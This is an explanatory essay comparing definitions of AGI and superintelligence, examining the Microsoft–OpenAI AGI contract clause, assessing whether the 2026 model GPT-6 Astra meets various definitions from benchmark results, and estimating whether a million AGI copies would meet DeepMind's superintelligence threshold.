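Some definitions explicitly exclude physical work. Under the remote-work standard, an AI is AGI if it can do any job that a person could do through a computer, including joining calls, learning the company's systems and finishing long projects. METR's definition is similar but requires only the "vast majority" of non-physical work, so an AI could still qualify if there were one profession it couldn't do.

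The remote-work standard is easier to picture than the charter's because companies already know how to hire and assess remote contractors. But an AI could meet either standard without meeting the other. An AI that could do every remote job and no others would meet the remote-work standard, but it would fail the charter's if physical jobs count. Robots that could drive, cook, clean, pack boxes and do routine office work, but couldn't do scientific research or run a company, would meet the charter's standard if the jobs they could do made up 60% of all jobs. They would still fail the remote-work standard.

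Some remote jobs, such as piloting drones, consist of controlling machines. Skill at remote work may or may not carry over to robots in general, and the standard doesn't require it to.

### From most work to nearly all of it

Surveys of AI researchers use a more demanding milestone, high-level machine intelligence, which Sarma and colleagues summarise as machines outperforming humans at every task. In their survey question, Katja Grace and colleagues also specify that the machines must work unaided and more cheaply than human workers. They ask respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. "Every task" includes physical work such as rewiring a house, so the survey's median dates for this milestone shouldn't be read as dates for a brilliant remote worker.

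The "Replacement AI" of Hendrycks and colleagues is nearly as broad. It also has to do physical tasks, and its arrival would make human labour economically obsolete. It must be cheaper than people, which matters a great deal for robots. A hotel would keep a cleaner who does an adequate job for $15 a room rather than use a robot that cleans perfectly for $200 a room. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish Replacement AI, which they see as "economy-level" AI, from AGI, which they see as human-level AI.

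METR describes transformative AI as a concept that emphasises change in society comparable to the industrial revolution. Unlike the previous definitions, this one contains no list of tasks, so the AI could be narrow. Steam engines helped to transform the economy without being able to think, and a set of specialised AIs for chemistry, logistics and chip design might do the same, but only if they were widely used.

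A related test, which METR attributes to Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, is 10% annual growth in world output. The world economy has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it roughly every 23 years. At 10%, it would double about every seven. Such growth seems unlikely to last without much faster construction, manufacturing and energy production, so this test probably requires a lot of physical work even though it doesn't mention any.

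### A definition with money attached

For years, Microsoft and OpenAI had a contract that depended on the meaning of AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause to July 2019, when Microsoft first invested and OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion in OpenAI by October 2025.

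OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried about a premature declaration, according to Fortune. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported on a safeguard in the companies' 2023 agreement. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, the agreement kept a version of the charter's definition but also required the systems to generate the maximum returns due to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. In the passage that Willison quotes, the systems need only "the ability to generate" those profits, so OpenAI would not have had to earn the money first, but somebody would have had to judge whether it could. Either version made an early declaration much harder, because OpenAI was losing money at the time and did not expect an annual profit until 2029.

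In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure. Under the terms announced by OpenAI (2025), an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI. Two of the terms were tied explicitly to the panel's verdict:

- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

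Microsoft's exclusivity would also end when AGI was reached, but its basic rights to models and products no longer depended on AGI. Those rights would run through 2032 and include models built after AGI.

The announcement named no panel members and gave no test for them to apply. In February 2026 the companies said the contractual definition was unchanged but didn't publish it.

The current terms date from 27 April 2026, and the announcement by OpenAI (2026) does not mention AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force, and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) read the terms the same way. That is clearly right for the revenue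 share, but a little less certain for research methods, because the announcement does not mention them.

Over seven years, the companies replaced an undefined term with a profit figure, then a panel of judges, and finally calendar dates. OpenAI gave simplicity and flexibility as its reasons, and it also gained the right to sell its products through any cloud provider, so the change doesn't show that AGI can't be defined. But it matters to anyone drafting a contract or a forecasting question that two companies with strong reasons to get the definition right ended up not using one.

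### When economic tests give the wrong answer

Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the iPhone has generated billions of dollars without being generally intelligent, so profits are poor evidence of AGI. This is a strong objection to any definition based only on profit, but it hardly affects the charter's definition, since an iPhone can't do most people's jobs.

The opposite error occurs when an ability exists but few people use it. Remote work is an example. Dey and colleagues found that in 2017 and 2018, only about a quarter of the employees who could feasibly work from home did so for whole days, or 11% of all employees. They suggest that some employers didn't want to pay for equipment or worried about supervision. After the pandemic began, 31% of workers had switched to working from home by the first week of April 2020, according to one estimate they cite. The jobs had hardly changed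 in a month. Counting remote workers before the pandemic would have underestimated how many people could work remotely by a factor of about four.

Tests that require deployment, such as 10% growth, could misdate AGI in the same way. Cotra doubts that deployment would lag for long inside the AI industry. She guesses a couple of years at most, because AI companies are already trying hard to automate their own work. Her preferred milestone, which deliberately depends on deployment, is a self-sufficient AI population, meaning AI systems, chips, power plants and robots that could keep making more AIs if every human died. She wants forecasts to reflect any disagreement about how fast companies would build all that.

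The work people are paid to do also changes over time. In 1800 most American workers farmed. Machines now do most of that work, and employers pay people for other things. If AI makes today's office work almost free, the work that remains economically valuable will be whatever AI still does badly, and AI could remain unable to do "most" of it indefinitely. A definition can avoid this problem by using a fixed list of jobs, such as those that existed in 2018.

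Despite these problems, there is a good case for defining AGI by work. Most people who ask when AGI will arrive want to know what will happen to jobs, companies and research, and test scores are only indirect evidence of that. Work is also harder to fake than a test score, because developers can't train on cases that don't exist yet, such as next year's lawsuits. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI companies sometimes train on data very similar to the tests, and Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years, with scores too close to the maximum to be informative.

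Sales figures are weaker evidence than they look, since developers can sell below cost and customers may buy out of curiosity. A better test would be to give an AI a random sample of real remote jobs for several months, have clients judge the results without knowing who produced them, and report the cost. This would measure the AI's ability to do the work before employers adopt it.

The table compares the main definitions. "Unclear" means that the wording allows either reading.

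| Definition | Physical work? | Low cost? | Actual deployment? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | No | No | No |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Unclear | Not stated | No |
| AGI, METR | No | Not stated | Unclear |
| Any remote job | No | Not stated | No |
| $100 billion profit test, as reported | No | Only enough to make a profit | Unclear |
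| High-level machine intelligence | Yes | Yes | No |
| Replacement AI | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transformative AI | Not necessarily | Not stated | Yes |
| 10% world growth | Probably, in practice | Not stated | Yes |

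## Do the AI systems of 2026 count as AGI?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a good test case because two of the most influential people in the industry said within days that AGI had arrived. Astra meets the loosest definitions of AGI and clearly fails the most demanding ones. For several definitions in between, the measurements needed to judge it are missing.

### What Brockman and Huang said

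OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch briefing that Astra might turn out to be the model that brought AGI. He ended with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). He also said "I think we're there", but left readers to decide for themselves whether Astra qualified, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026). He was less definite in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the announcement, where he guessed that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold.

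Three days after the launch, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on X. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Marcus also asked whether Huang had a financial incentive, Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. Huang does have one, since Nvidia sells the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra, which is a reason to check his claim but not to reject it. Huang had already declared AGI in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where the test was whether an AI could create a billion-dollar company. He did not mention that test in his September post.

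On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association, published *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which compares Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades. The paper found that neither man had named a definition, a test or a threshold. Brockman came closest in the Stratechery interview, where he said that what matters is a system that can learn from its users and adapt to their needs. A spam filter can also do this, so the test would need a list of tasks and a required level of performance to pick out AGI.

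### What Astra can do

The AGI Society lists Astra's scores on a range of tests, including the five below. The last column gives the scores of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, released in July.

| Test | What it asks | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn unfamiliar games without instructions | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | 7.8% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve extremely hard mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% |
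| OSWorld 2.0 | Operate a computer | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office workflows | 41.4% | 18.1% |

ARC-AGI-3 produced the most famous of these numbers. Its turn-based games don't explain their rules, so a player has to explore, guess the goal and work out how the game behaves before planning a route. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, tried the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game.

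ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long sessions. That run cost $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the run with the standard harness.

The choice of harness affected Astra's score more than its reasoning effort did. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the second harness with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the standard harness at maximum effort. The article also corrects a popular comparison, which The Next Web itself had published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol had used the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times Sol's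 score.

ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. This seems a little harsh, because human players remember what they were just thinking. A person who remembered only their notes between turns would be tested on note-taking as well as learning. The 62.7% score is better for comparing different companies' models, and the 99.9% score is closer to what a customer gets.

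With the second harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could finish the games.

Even so, ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI, and said when it launched the test that a saturated score would not be proof of AGI. The games are small, their rules never change, and each has a definite goal. An AI that learns a maze in a few moves might still be unable to work out why a company's best customer has stopped ordering. A saturated test also can't reveal the remaining gaps, which is why ARC Prize keeps making new tests.

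Astra's 72.6% score on OSWorld includes credit for partly finished tasks and covers only a subset of tasks that work without internet access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. It therefore doesn't mean that Astra finishes 72.6% of the jobs people do on computers.

Wu Jiangfeng (2026), writing on the Chinese news site Huxiu, concludes from the scores that Astra matches or beats people when the rules are clear and someone can check the answer, but often fails when procedures are long and goals are vague. The scores fit this pattern, but five tests with different scoring rules are weak evidence for it. OpenAI's tables also leave out human scores, so a reader can't tell whether 41.4% on AutomationBench is better or worse than a typical office worker would do. The tables do show fast improvement, since Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on that test in about two months.

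Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released the same week as Astra, scored higher on two broad benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, Astra scored 57.2% with tools, against 65.0% for Fable 5.1. On Artificial Analysis's index of tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Fable 5.1 scored 65.7. Anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its breadth should probably say the same of Fable 5.1.

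Astra also shouldn't get credit for everything OpenAI's systems can do. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society points out that abilities spread across several systems don't show that any one of them is general. Astra did help to prove a separate new result, that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers are at most 186 apart. The best previous limit was 240.

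At least three companies now have a system that learns the ARC-AGI-3 games about as well as Astra does. ARC Prize's *Results* lists three newer models from November 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. It doesn't say which harness was used, so the small differences between these scores may mean nothing. Some other recent models scored far lower, including xAI's Grok 4.7 at 10.05% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%.

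### Verdicts, definition by definition

| Definition | Does Astra meet it? | Deciding point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter | No verdict possible | The scale has no mark for human level |
| Emerging AGI, Morris and colleagues | Yes | The chatbots of 2024 already met it |
| Competent AGI, Morris and colleagues | Possibly | No broad comparison with skilled adults |
| Efficient learning, Chollet | Only for one kind of game | Enormous training beforehand |
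| AGI, Hendrycks and colleagues | Almost certainly not | Needs full marks on all ten abilities |
| "Generally smarter than humans", OpenAI | A matter of opinion | No list of tasks |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter | Not if physical jobs count, and probably not otherwise | Share of work, need for supervision |
| AGI, METR | No | Projects lasting several months |
| Any remote job | No | A single job it can't do is enough |
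| $100 billion profit test, as reported | Not shown | Somebody would have to judge future profits |
| High-level machine intelligence | No | Physical work |
| Replacement AI | No | Physical work |
| Self-sufficient AI population | No | People still run the mines, factories and power plants |
| Transformative AI | No | No change yet on the scale of the industrial revolution |
| 10% world growth | No | Growth is nowhere near it |

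Competent AGI is the most borderline case. It requires AI to perform at least as well as the median skilled adult at most non-physical tasks. In early 2026 Todd argued that AI did not yet meet this standard. He said it was worse than almost everyone at projects longer than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, that it often failed at simple web navigation, and that it couldn't learn from more than about a week's worth of experience. Astra has narrowed at least the gap in web navigation. In OpenAI's demonstration, it formatted a legal contract and built a 3D game while searching for food and booking a tennis court.

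The main obstacle to calling Astra a Competent AGI is that the published scores don't compare it with skilled adults across most kinds of mental work. Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, is unconvinced for other reasons. He told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. This is a weak objection to the Competent AGI label, because a system can be better than the median professional without having a creative spark or doing anything that a leading researcher couldn't.

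By Chollet's standard, ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence of Astra's ability to learn the games themselves. But his formula also counts prior knowledge and practice, and Astra's training used more than 100,000 processors. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would have read far less, yet would learn and reason better. People don't meet that standard either. ARC Prize sets a lower one, the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra has shown this for only a few kinds of puzzle, which is far from the full range of human skills.

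Astra's score under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition again depends on where the model ends and the infrastructure begins. In OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, Astra can keep notes during long jobs and search its earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a workaround for missing memory, but Brockman told Stratechery that whether memory sits in the model or in a scratchpad is a detail. Accepting Brockman's view would raise Astra's score, but probably not to 100%, which would require perfect marks in every ability tested, including speed and musical rhythm.

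Under OpenAI's charter, even an AI that did all remote work perfectly would not qualify as AGI if physical jobs count. If they don't count, Astra would have to outperform people at more than half of remote work with little supervision, and its scores on professional tasks don't suggest that it can. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that GPT-5.6 succeeded in moving some old iTunes playlists to Spotify but needed three hours of supervision. This is one anecdote about the previous model, so it only illustrates what "highly autonomous" excludes.

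Halperin also suggests watching interest rates for signs of the economic kinds of AGI. As a rule of thumb, an extra percentage point of expected growth should add about a point to real interest rates, so investors who expected 10% growth would push real rates towards 10%. Real rates are far below that, and Astra's release barely moved them. Investors do not seem to be preparing for explosive growth, though they could be wrong.

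### Ten tasks and a bet

In December 2024, Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists the bet's ten tasks, which exclude physical ones such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. Marcus and Brundage agree that doing eight of the ten would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. If AI can do eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. A panel of judges will decide the result.

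- **Ordinary adults** might manage four of the tasks: following a new film and knowing when to laugh, understanding a new novel just as well, writing short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts, and learning almost any new video game within hours.
- **Experts** might manage two: writing persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and producing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
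- **The most proficient humans** might manage one or more of the other four: Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays, Nobel-calibre discoveries, and turning mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

An AI that did everything expected of ordinary adults and experts would score only six, so it would also need to do two of the four hardest tasks.

When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the bet's ten tasks, according to a post quoted in the Physics Forums thread *On Progress Toward AGI*. Zero now looks too low, though a firm verdict would require a task-by-task assessment of Astra. ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of progress on video games, but its games are simpler than most commercial ones. Formalising the Navier–Stokes proof is one example of the proof task, for which the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20. The judges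 might accept the Navier–Stokes solution as a Nobel-calibre discovery, but a different model found it, and the bet doesn't allow a separate system for every task. An AI that can't write a great book or screenplay could still reach eight if it succeeded at all the other tasks.

Forrester objects that several of the tasks look more like superintelligence than AGI, and notes that Marcus also helped to develop Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which uses a well-educated adult as its standard. The objection seems right, because an ordinary adult would score about four and hardly anyone alive would score eight. Although passing would be very good evidence of AGI, an AI that failed could still be as general as a person. Roytburg's article obscures how hard the tasks are by presenting them as things that a well-educated adult can do, including writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay.

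### The case that AGI is already here

In 2023, long before Astra, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued that language models already qualified as AGI because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Agüera y Arcas told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much wider range of abilities. To predict the next word of a text, a model has to learn a lot about the world the text describes. By contrast, some people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or play chess.

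This is a good argument for the "general" in AGI, but it doesn't establish any particular level of ability. By this standard, a model that could barely write a paragraph was an AGI, so knowing that AGI had arrived wouldn't help us predict what would happen to jobs or research.

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks go further in a 2026 comment in *Nature*, arguing that AI already has human-level intelligence. Their evidence includes benchmark results and success at the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. Dean Ball's claim about Claude Opus 4.5 was bolder in another way, because he applied OpenAI's work-based definition.

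Supporters of these claims could also point out that we call people generally intelligent even though each of them lacks the skills for most professions. An accountant who can't write software, speak Korean or diagnose a rash still counts, so it seems inconsistent to disqualify an AI for failing at some kinds of office work.

The best answer is that the accountant could learn. She might become a passable programmer in a few years, and she gets better at her own job every month without anyone retraining her. Replying to Ball in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra writes that AI agents lag behind people in learning on the job and in flexible long-term memory. She thinks this explains why they do worse on long, open-ended projects while beating experts at one-off tasks, and she doubts that a better harness would fix it. Astra's results weaken her doubt about harnesses somewhat, because a better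 one raised its score on a test of learning from 62.7% to 99.9%. But each ARC game is short, and learning a job takes months.

In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply to the *Nature* comment, arguing that benchmarks isolate narrow skills, that developers train on similar questions, and that a system can produce the right output by the wrong process. Pigeons trained to pick out photographs with people in them could do it with new photographs too, but nobody concluded that they could reason abstractly. In another study, language models often gave news sources the same reliability ratings as human judges. When the evidence was thin, though, people tended to withhold judgment while the models answered confidently.

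The study of news sources is the most useful part of the reply because it identifies a failure that matters in practice. An adviser who is equally confident with and without evidence is dangerous, even if most of the advice is right. The more general complaint about process is less convincing. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to Legg and Hutter's definition as the historical standard, but that definition adds up an agent's rewards regardless of how it obtains them, so a pigeon that succeeded in enough environments would count as intelligent.

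Their evidence also comes from earlier systems. They dismiss AI's mathematical results as mostly rapid search and recombination of known techniques, on isolated and sometimes obscure problems. That view is hard to maintain after the Navier–Stokes result, and ARC-AGI-3 tests adaptation to something new, which they said was missing. Their doubts about persistent goals and long projects have held up better.

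Todd and Cotra both worry about what people will conclude if they accept that AGI is already here. Todd calls the claim "rhetorically deflationary" because it invites the thought that AGI was never a big deal. Cotra suspects that many people who say we have AGI would find her forecasts of self-sufficient AI absolutely crazy. Two people who agree that AGI has arrived may therefore still disagree greatly about the next ten years.

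### Is the word still useful?

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, thinks it is time to stop using the term "AGI". She describes it as a "fuzzy cloud" of related ideas. In her view, the term was good enough when AI could only filter spam or read postcodes, because all of those ideas were far off, but today's systems fit some of them and not others. Serious people announced that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while others said it was a decade or more away. One person may use the term for a chatbot with tools, and another for an AI that could run civilisation without humans.

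The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving makes a similar comparison, with a drive to the Bay Area. For someone setting out from New York, "the Bay Area" is enough to choose a road, but once they reach Oakland they need an address. The comparison understates the problem with the term "AGI" a little, because a driver usually knows the address from the start, while people who talk about AGI often mean different things without realising it.

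Toner recommends naming the event one cares about, such as fully automated AI research, AI as adaptable as a person, or AI that no longer needs people to keep it running. This is good advice for forecasters, but these terms are vague too. Asking whether Astra is "as adaptable as a person" would restart the argument about harnesses, and even Cotra expects a period when nobody will be sure whether AI is self-sufficient. Toner would keep "superintelligence" for now because it is still far enough from today's systems to be a useful direction, though one of her readers replied that its meaning is already shifting. Toner goes too far in saying that "AGI" stopped being useful in 2022. Astra doesn't qualify under most of the demanding definitions, so the word is still informative when its user says which definition they mean.

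The philosopher W. B. Gallie was more pessimistic about words like this. He called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested", meaning that competent people will always dispute them because applying them involves a value judgement as well as a description. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* argues that AGI partly fits this account and predicts that better AI will not end the dispute by itself. The reaction to Astra fits the prediction well, since ARC Prize and OpenAI agree on the 99.9% result but still disagree about what to call the system.

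But evidence can settle more than this suggests. The paper found that tests of skill acquisition, based on evidence from 2024 and 2025, did not support the claim that AGI had arrived. The best ARC-AGI-2 score in the 2025 competition was 24%, but ARC Prize now lists Astra at 95% under different conditions. If an AI could do every job, mental and physical, more cheaply than people, almost everyone except those who also require consciousness would call it AGI. The value judgements matter most for systems like Astra, which are excellent at some things and poor at others.

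Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, makes a mathematical argument that no system is general in an absolute sense. Majumdar measures generality as an average over tasks:

$$G_\mu(A; B) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \mu}\left[\Pi(\tau, A; B)\right]$$

$A$ is the AI, $B$ is its budget of computing power, time and other resources, and $\tau$ is a task drawn at random from a mix of tasks $\mu$. $\Pi$ is how well the AI does at that task, so $G$ is its expected performance on the mix. $G$ is not defined without a mix of tasks, and Majumdar concludes that AGI claims that don't specify a mix are undefined, not false.

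Whether Astra is good at "most tasks" can depend on the mix of tasks a person has in mind. If the only tasks were the mathematics in FrontierMath and the office workflows in AutomationBench, Astra's scores could be treated as success rates and averaged. With 90% mathematics, the average is 0.9 × 97.6 + 0.1 × 41.4, or about 92%. With 90% office workflows, it is about 47%.

Majumdar also proves that arbitrarily small changes in the mix of tasks can make an AI lose its AGI status. If performance runs from 0 to 1 and only 1% of the tasks change, the average can move by at most 0.01. The AI may drop below the threshold for AGI, but it will be almost exactly as useful as before. Small changes to every task at once are a more serious worry, since rewording all the questions could in principle cause a large drop in performance.

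Majumdar's last result is that no computable procedure can correctly certify every AGI and reject everything else. The proof uses the same kind of reasoning that rules out a perfect bug detector for software. People still test software, though, and they could test Astra on a random sample of 1,000 tasks. That would estimate what share of the full set Astra can do to within about three percentage points, but someone would first have to decide which tasks to sample from.

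## What does superintelligence require beyond AGI?

Superintelligence requires a much higher level of ability than AGI, across at least as wide a range of tasks. Bostrom defined it in 1998 as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. An AI that only matched the best physicist, novelist and diplomat in their own fields would not meet this definition, although no human has come close to that combination of abilities.

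### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes three forms of superintelligence. One is speed superintelligence, which can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. At 10,000 times human speed, Bostrom writes, a mind could produce a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Four hours at that speed equals about four and a half years of non-stop human thought.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many very general domains. Each member can be ordinary. Today's companies and research communities don't qualify, but a sufficiently large and well-organised group could.

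A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, much as humans are smarter than chimpanzees. Chimpanzees wouldn't invent calculus even if one had a thousand years to think or a million worked together.

The differences between the three kinds of superintelligence matter a lot for deciding whether a particular system is superintelligent. They might not matter in the long run, because Bostrom argues that any of the three could eventually build the other two. Once one AGI exists, its developers can make many copies of it and speed it up by buying better computers, but neither step is certain to produce better-quality thinking.

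### DeepMind's threshold

Genewein and colleagues set the most specific recent threshold. Their ASI must beat tens of thousands of experts who have ten years and 2010 technology, in perhaps a tenth of that time, on virtually all tasks that interest people. The experts can organise themselves in whatever way works best, so if a problem suits one genius better than a committee, the ASI has to beat the genius.

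The 2010 date prevents the experts from building an ASI and giving it the problem, because ten years from that starting point isn't enough time to build one. Even with better chips every year, the real AI field went in the 2010s from programs that struggled to recognise objects in photographs to GPT-3, which wrote fluent text but was far from AGI.

A fixed date also keeps the threshold from rising each time experts get a better AI assistant. The drawback is that an AI could beat the experts of 2010 and still lose to those of 2030, who will have AI tools. It would count as an ASI without being much use to the 2030 experts.

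Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition that needs no date, under which an AI is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with the help of a large group of humans. They call this the "human obsolescence" definition and reject it, partly because it could set a much higher bar. Suppose an AI solves 90 out of 100 hard engineering problems alone and 97 with human help, while the humans solve only 20 without it. The AI far outperforms the humans, but it would not qualify as an ASI because their help still improves its results. Genewein and colleagues also think the definition could lead people to assume that humans would have no role. Even if people could add nothing to an ASI's thinking, somebody would still have to use it to produce things that people want.

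OpenAI used another standard in an April 2026 policy document, which defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI", according to gentic.news. How hard this standard is to meet depends heavily on which AI the humans have. If they have the same one, they can copy its answers, so it can outperform them only when they make its answers worse. The standard is much easier to meet if they have last year's model.

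### Would a million AGIs pass?

Counting person-years is one way to gauge how demanding DeepMind's threshold is. If there are 30,000 experts, they do 300,000 person-years of work in ten years, and the AI has one year to do better. A million copies of an AGI running nonstop would each work 8,760 hours in that year, compared with about 2,000 for a human employee. Together they would do the equivalent of 4.38 million person-years of work, almost 15 times as much as the experts.

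A million copies is a realistic number. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year chips provide about 1.5 times as much computing power for the same money, spending on them grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. Multiplying these gives 11.25, which they round down to tenfold annual growth in effective computing power. At that rate, a developer with only enough computers for one copy could run a million copies six years later. The developer would probably start with far more than one, because training a model takes much more computing power than running it.

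The number of hours isn't enough to settle the question, because some steps can't start until earlier ones finish. Suppose that $s$ of the experts' ten years consist of such steps, and that the rest of the work divides perfectly among any number of workers. If each copy is as good as an expert and thinks at human speed, the time the copies need, in years, is

$$T = \frac{s + 0.03\,(10 - s)}{4.38}$$

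Here 0.03 is the number of experts divided by the number of copies, and 4.38 is the number of hours each copy works in a year divided by the number each expert works. The copies finish within a year only if $s$ is below about 4.2 years. Adding more copies hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would raise the limit to just 4.38 years. Increasing their speed helps much more. If the copies thought ten times as fast, they could finish in about 12 weeks even if every step had to wait for the one before.

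The formula assumes that every copy is as good as an expert, which may be far too generous. Genewein and colleagues describe their AGI as median human level, but they also equate it with Morris and colleagues' Competent AGI, which matches the median *skilled* adult. Depending on which level is meant, a million copies would be like a million average physicists, by far the largest physics institute in history, or a million average adults, most of whom couldn't pass a physics degree. They would probably be closer to the physicists, because AI is already superhuman in many respects and the first AGI would be too.

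The copies would also have advantages that no human organisation has. Training a surgeon takes well over a decade, and training a second takes just as long. Developers could train one AI surgeon and copy it, along with everything it has learned from experience. They could start thousands of copies when demand is high and pause them later without losing anything.

The copies could also share what they learn. If one found out on Monday that a chemical reaction fails above 80°C, all the others could know by Tuesday. Copies with the same design can even share changes to their neural networks, without putting the lesson into words.

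Sharing has limits because, as Genewein and colleagues note, watching someone else's actions isn't always enough to learn how to make good decisions. For example, if one copy gives a drug mainly to the sickest patients, the records will show that people who took it died more often. A copy that only read the records might conclude that the drug was harmful, while the copy that chose the patients would know they were already sicker.

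Coordination could use up much of the extra labour. Ten workers form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and a million form about 500 billion. A hierarchy avoids most of those conversations. If each manager had ten subordinates, six levels below the top would be enough for a million workers, but information could get lost at each level. AI copies should lose less than people because they can pass on complete records instead of summaries, but someone still has to decide which of a million records matter.

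Identical copies also tend to make identical mistakes. If three independent reviewers each miss a type of error 10% of the time, all three will miss it only 0.1% of the time, but three copies with the same blind spot may all miss it 10% of the time. Developers could reduce this problem by training different specialists, but these would have more trouble sharing what they learn because they would be less alike.

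The most serious doubt is whether many ordinary minds can match the insight of one exceptional mind. Bostrom points out that one genius wrote *In Search of Lost Time*, and that an office building full of hack writers probably couldn't produce an equivalent. A 1999 chess game offers a rough test. Garry Kasparov played more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move after hearing suggestions from strong young players. The crowd played far better than its average member could have, but Kasparov won. A single game with a crude voting system is weak evidence, but it suggests that organisation can raise a group well above its average member without raising it above the best individual.

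There is also an argument that digital minds may be worse at insight because they can communicate so quickly. Neil Lawrence, whose work Genewein and colleagues discuss, thinks people form deep, abstract ideas partly because they can only take in and pass on a little information at a time. A machine without that limit may never need to compress information into a theory. Models trained on human writing seem able to reason with human abstractions, which weakens the argument, but Genewein and colleagues aren't sure this is enough.

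A million copies of an AGI would probably meet the threshold for superintelligence on work that divides into parts and is easy to check. For example, AI has already translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. The copies would be much less likely to meet the threshold on work that depends on one idea that none of them can have. Because the threshold covers virtually all tasks, a million copies of an AI that barely counts as AGI would probably fall short. If each copy were as good as an expert and thought several times faster than a person, they could easily meet it.

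### Why one field isn't enough

DeepMind's AlphaGo was superhuman at Go, and its AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues don't count either as ASI because each works in only one domain.

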